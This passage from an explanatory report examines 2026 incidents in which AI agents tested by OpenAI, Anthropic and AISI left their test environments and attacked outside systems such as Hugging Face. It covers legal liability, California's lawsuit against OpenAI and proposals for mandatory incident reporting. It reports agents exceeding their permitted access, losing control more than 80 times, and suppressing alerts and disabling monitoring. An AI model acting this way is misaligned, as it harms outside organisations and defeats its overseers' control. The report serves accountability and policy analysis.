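Three days after it identified the first incidents, Anthropic began contacting the organisations its models had attacked. AISI briefed authorities including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered its incident, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI later worked with GitHub to notify the users the agents had contacted.

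The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases as the same failure will lead to the wrong repairs. It will also put blame in the wrong place. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, Irregular's machines in the Anthropic case were open by mistake, and AISI opened its machines deliberately.

JFrog's software contained the flaws that OpenAI's agents used. But OpenAI ran its own copy, gave its agents a shared login to it, and placed it between expert hacking models and the internet. Suppliers can be expected to fix flaws once they learn of them, but JFrog had little control over how OpenAI used the product.

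Responsibility for the Claude incidents is harder to divide. According to BTW Media, Anthropic set the targets and Irregular ran the test environment. But the roles overlapped. Irregular invented the company name that matched a real one, while Anthropic's prompt wrongly ruled out internet access and its software contained the exit command that failed.

Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents it disclosed in July, because they happened on another company's machines. But it concedes in the same post that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. A developer that hires a tester still decides which model to supply and which safeguards to switch off, and it can ask for proof that the sandbox is isolated.

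AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree", but says the agents' conduct was more severe than it had expected.

### Laws that depend on intent

A person who knowingly broke into Hugging Face as the agents did would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. But guilt depends partly on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face.

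*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the US law firm Alston & Bird, considers three situations. In the simplest, someone tells an agent to hack a victim, and the agent is just a tool. In the second, someone gives a capable agent vague instructions, and a court may have to decide whether a break-in was foreseeable. The hardest is an intrusion that neither the developer nor the operator anticipated. OpenAI's case doesn't fit neatly into any of these, because its staff told the agents to hack, but only a practice target.

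Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that the Act's recklessness provision could apply to a company that switches off a hacking model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to the outside. But the provision covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result, so a prosecutor would still have to show that the company intended the access.

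Cohen and colleagues also cite the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers in 1988. An appeals court upheld the conviction of its creator, Robert Morris, although the worm had spread without further direction. Schneier asks why OpenAI shouldn't face charges too, since the worm was also an experiment that escaped the lab. But Morris deliberately released a program designed to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI was trying, however inadequately, to contain its agents.

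Earlier warnings could strengthen a case against a company. Alston & Bird notes that courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it, and that ignored alerts and disabled safety controls may also count as evidence. OpenAI's staff investigated the June alert, which makes deliberate ignorance harder to argue. However, they let the test continue despite what they found.

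British law has a similar problem. The basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain unauthorised access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that the offence may therefore not cover somebody who negligently or recklessly releases a harmful system. The London law firm published this on 23 July, when the only known case was American. Two days later, agents in a British government test began acting against outsiders. The firm also expects that the next organisation in OpenAI's position will find it harder to claim it could not have foreseen the consequences.

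Victims can bring civil claims under the US Act, but they have to prove a violation. In one early case, Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI browser that shopped through customers' accounts after Amazon had withdrawn permission. The court granted a preliminary order against Perplexity, but the order is on hold during an appeal. According to Alston & Bird, the court focused on the withdrawn permission, not on whether a person had directed each visit. That reasoning helps claimants somewhat, but OpenAI had not built its test to reach Hugging Face, whereas Perplexity's browser was meant to use customers' accounts.

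California has also passed a law that generally stops defendants in civil cases from escaping liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously. Claimants must still prove their case.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Federal AI legislation is moving slowly, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) identifies lawsuits under existing laws as one of the main ways to seek redress in the near term. The article argues that having to pay for harm gives companies a reason to look for risks before anyone is hurt.

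US states began pressing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) describes a group of 15 states demanding transparency from the company. Alabama followed with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, which it announced on 24 August in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Pennsylvania's announcement misleadingly says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which was in internal testing and which OpenAI never intended to release.

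California served its own subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, the state sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

The suit claims that OpenAI itself broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unfair and unlawful business practices, and that its practices are a public nuisance, which broadly means that they endanger the public. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and of misleading people about safety. The alleged harm includes risks to the public and to critical infrastructure as well as the damage at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *It’s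 the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's own account gives this claim considerable support, since the company had warnings in May, June and early July, before the hacking tests resumed. In its favour, OpenAI had replaced the package server before restarting them and believed this had fixed the problem.

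According to the complaint, as reported by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI officials told the state that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This allegation is hard to assess because Smalley doesn't explain what counts as a loss of control or how many incidents affected outsiders. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had found more cases of agents leaving their test environment but said those agents had stayed inside its own systems. In the complaint, California also accuses OpenAI of withholding details and answering subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages.

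California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money that people and organisations lost, and give up profits from the conduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court treated 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would come to:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

That would be a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted every misleading statement to every customer. Even so, an order controlling how OpenAI tests its models might affect the company more than the penalties would.

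OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misaligned agents, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general.

Models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into real systems, so the complaint about unequal treatment has some merit. But it is not a defense against the allegation that OpenAI misled the public. Neither Anthropic nor Meta has disclosed an attack of comparable size after similar warnings. In early December, the case was less than three weeks old and the allegations were untested.

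### Reporting and independent investigation

California's complaint about withheld information raises the question of who should investigate these incidents. METR has called for independent investigations into their root causes, and some readers of its report wanted the law to guarantee investigators the kind of access that US air-crash investigators have. For now, METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic depend on voluntary agreements, and AISI said in August that it was still working out the terms of its own.

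A legal duty to report incidents would give regulators information even when a company preferred not to let outsiders in. Its usefulness would depend largely on which incidents companies had to report. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used exposed logins to alter content on Hugging Face, but OpenAI disclosed this only in August. A rule limited to serious damage would probably not have covered the incident. If the rule also covered agents getting around their network restrictions, it might have prompted a report in May, because an internal team had noticed unauthorised internet access around then.

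The deadline would matter too. Anthropic published its first account within six days and later had to correct it, while OpenAI's full report took more than a month. Companies would not have to choose between speed and accuracy if they first sent a short notice to the affected organisations and a regulator, then followed it with a detailed report.

Voluntary disclosure also exposes companies to legal risk. According to Boone, California's suit cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds may therefore give its opponents more evidence than one that barely looks. Mandatory reporting would reduce that disadvantage only if it also required companies to search their records.
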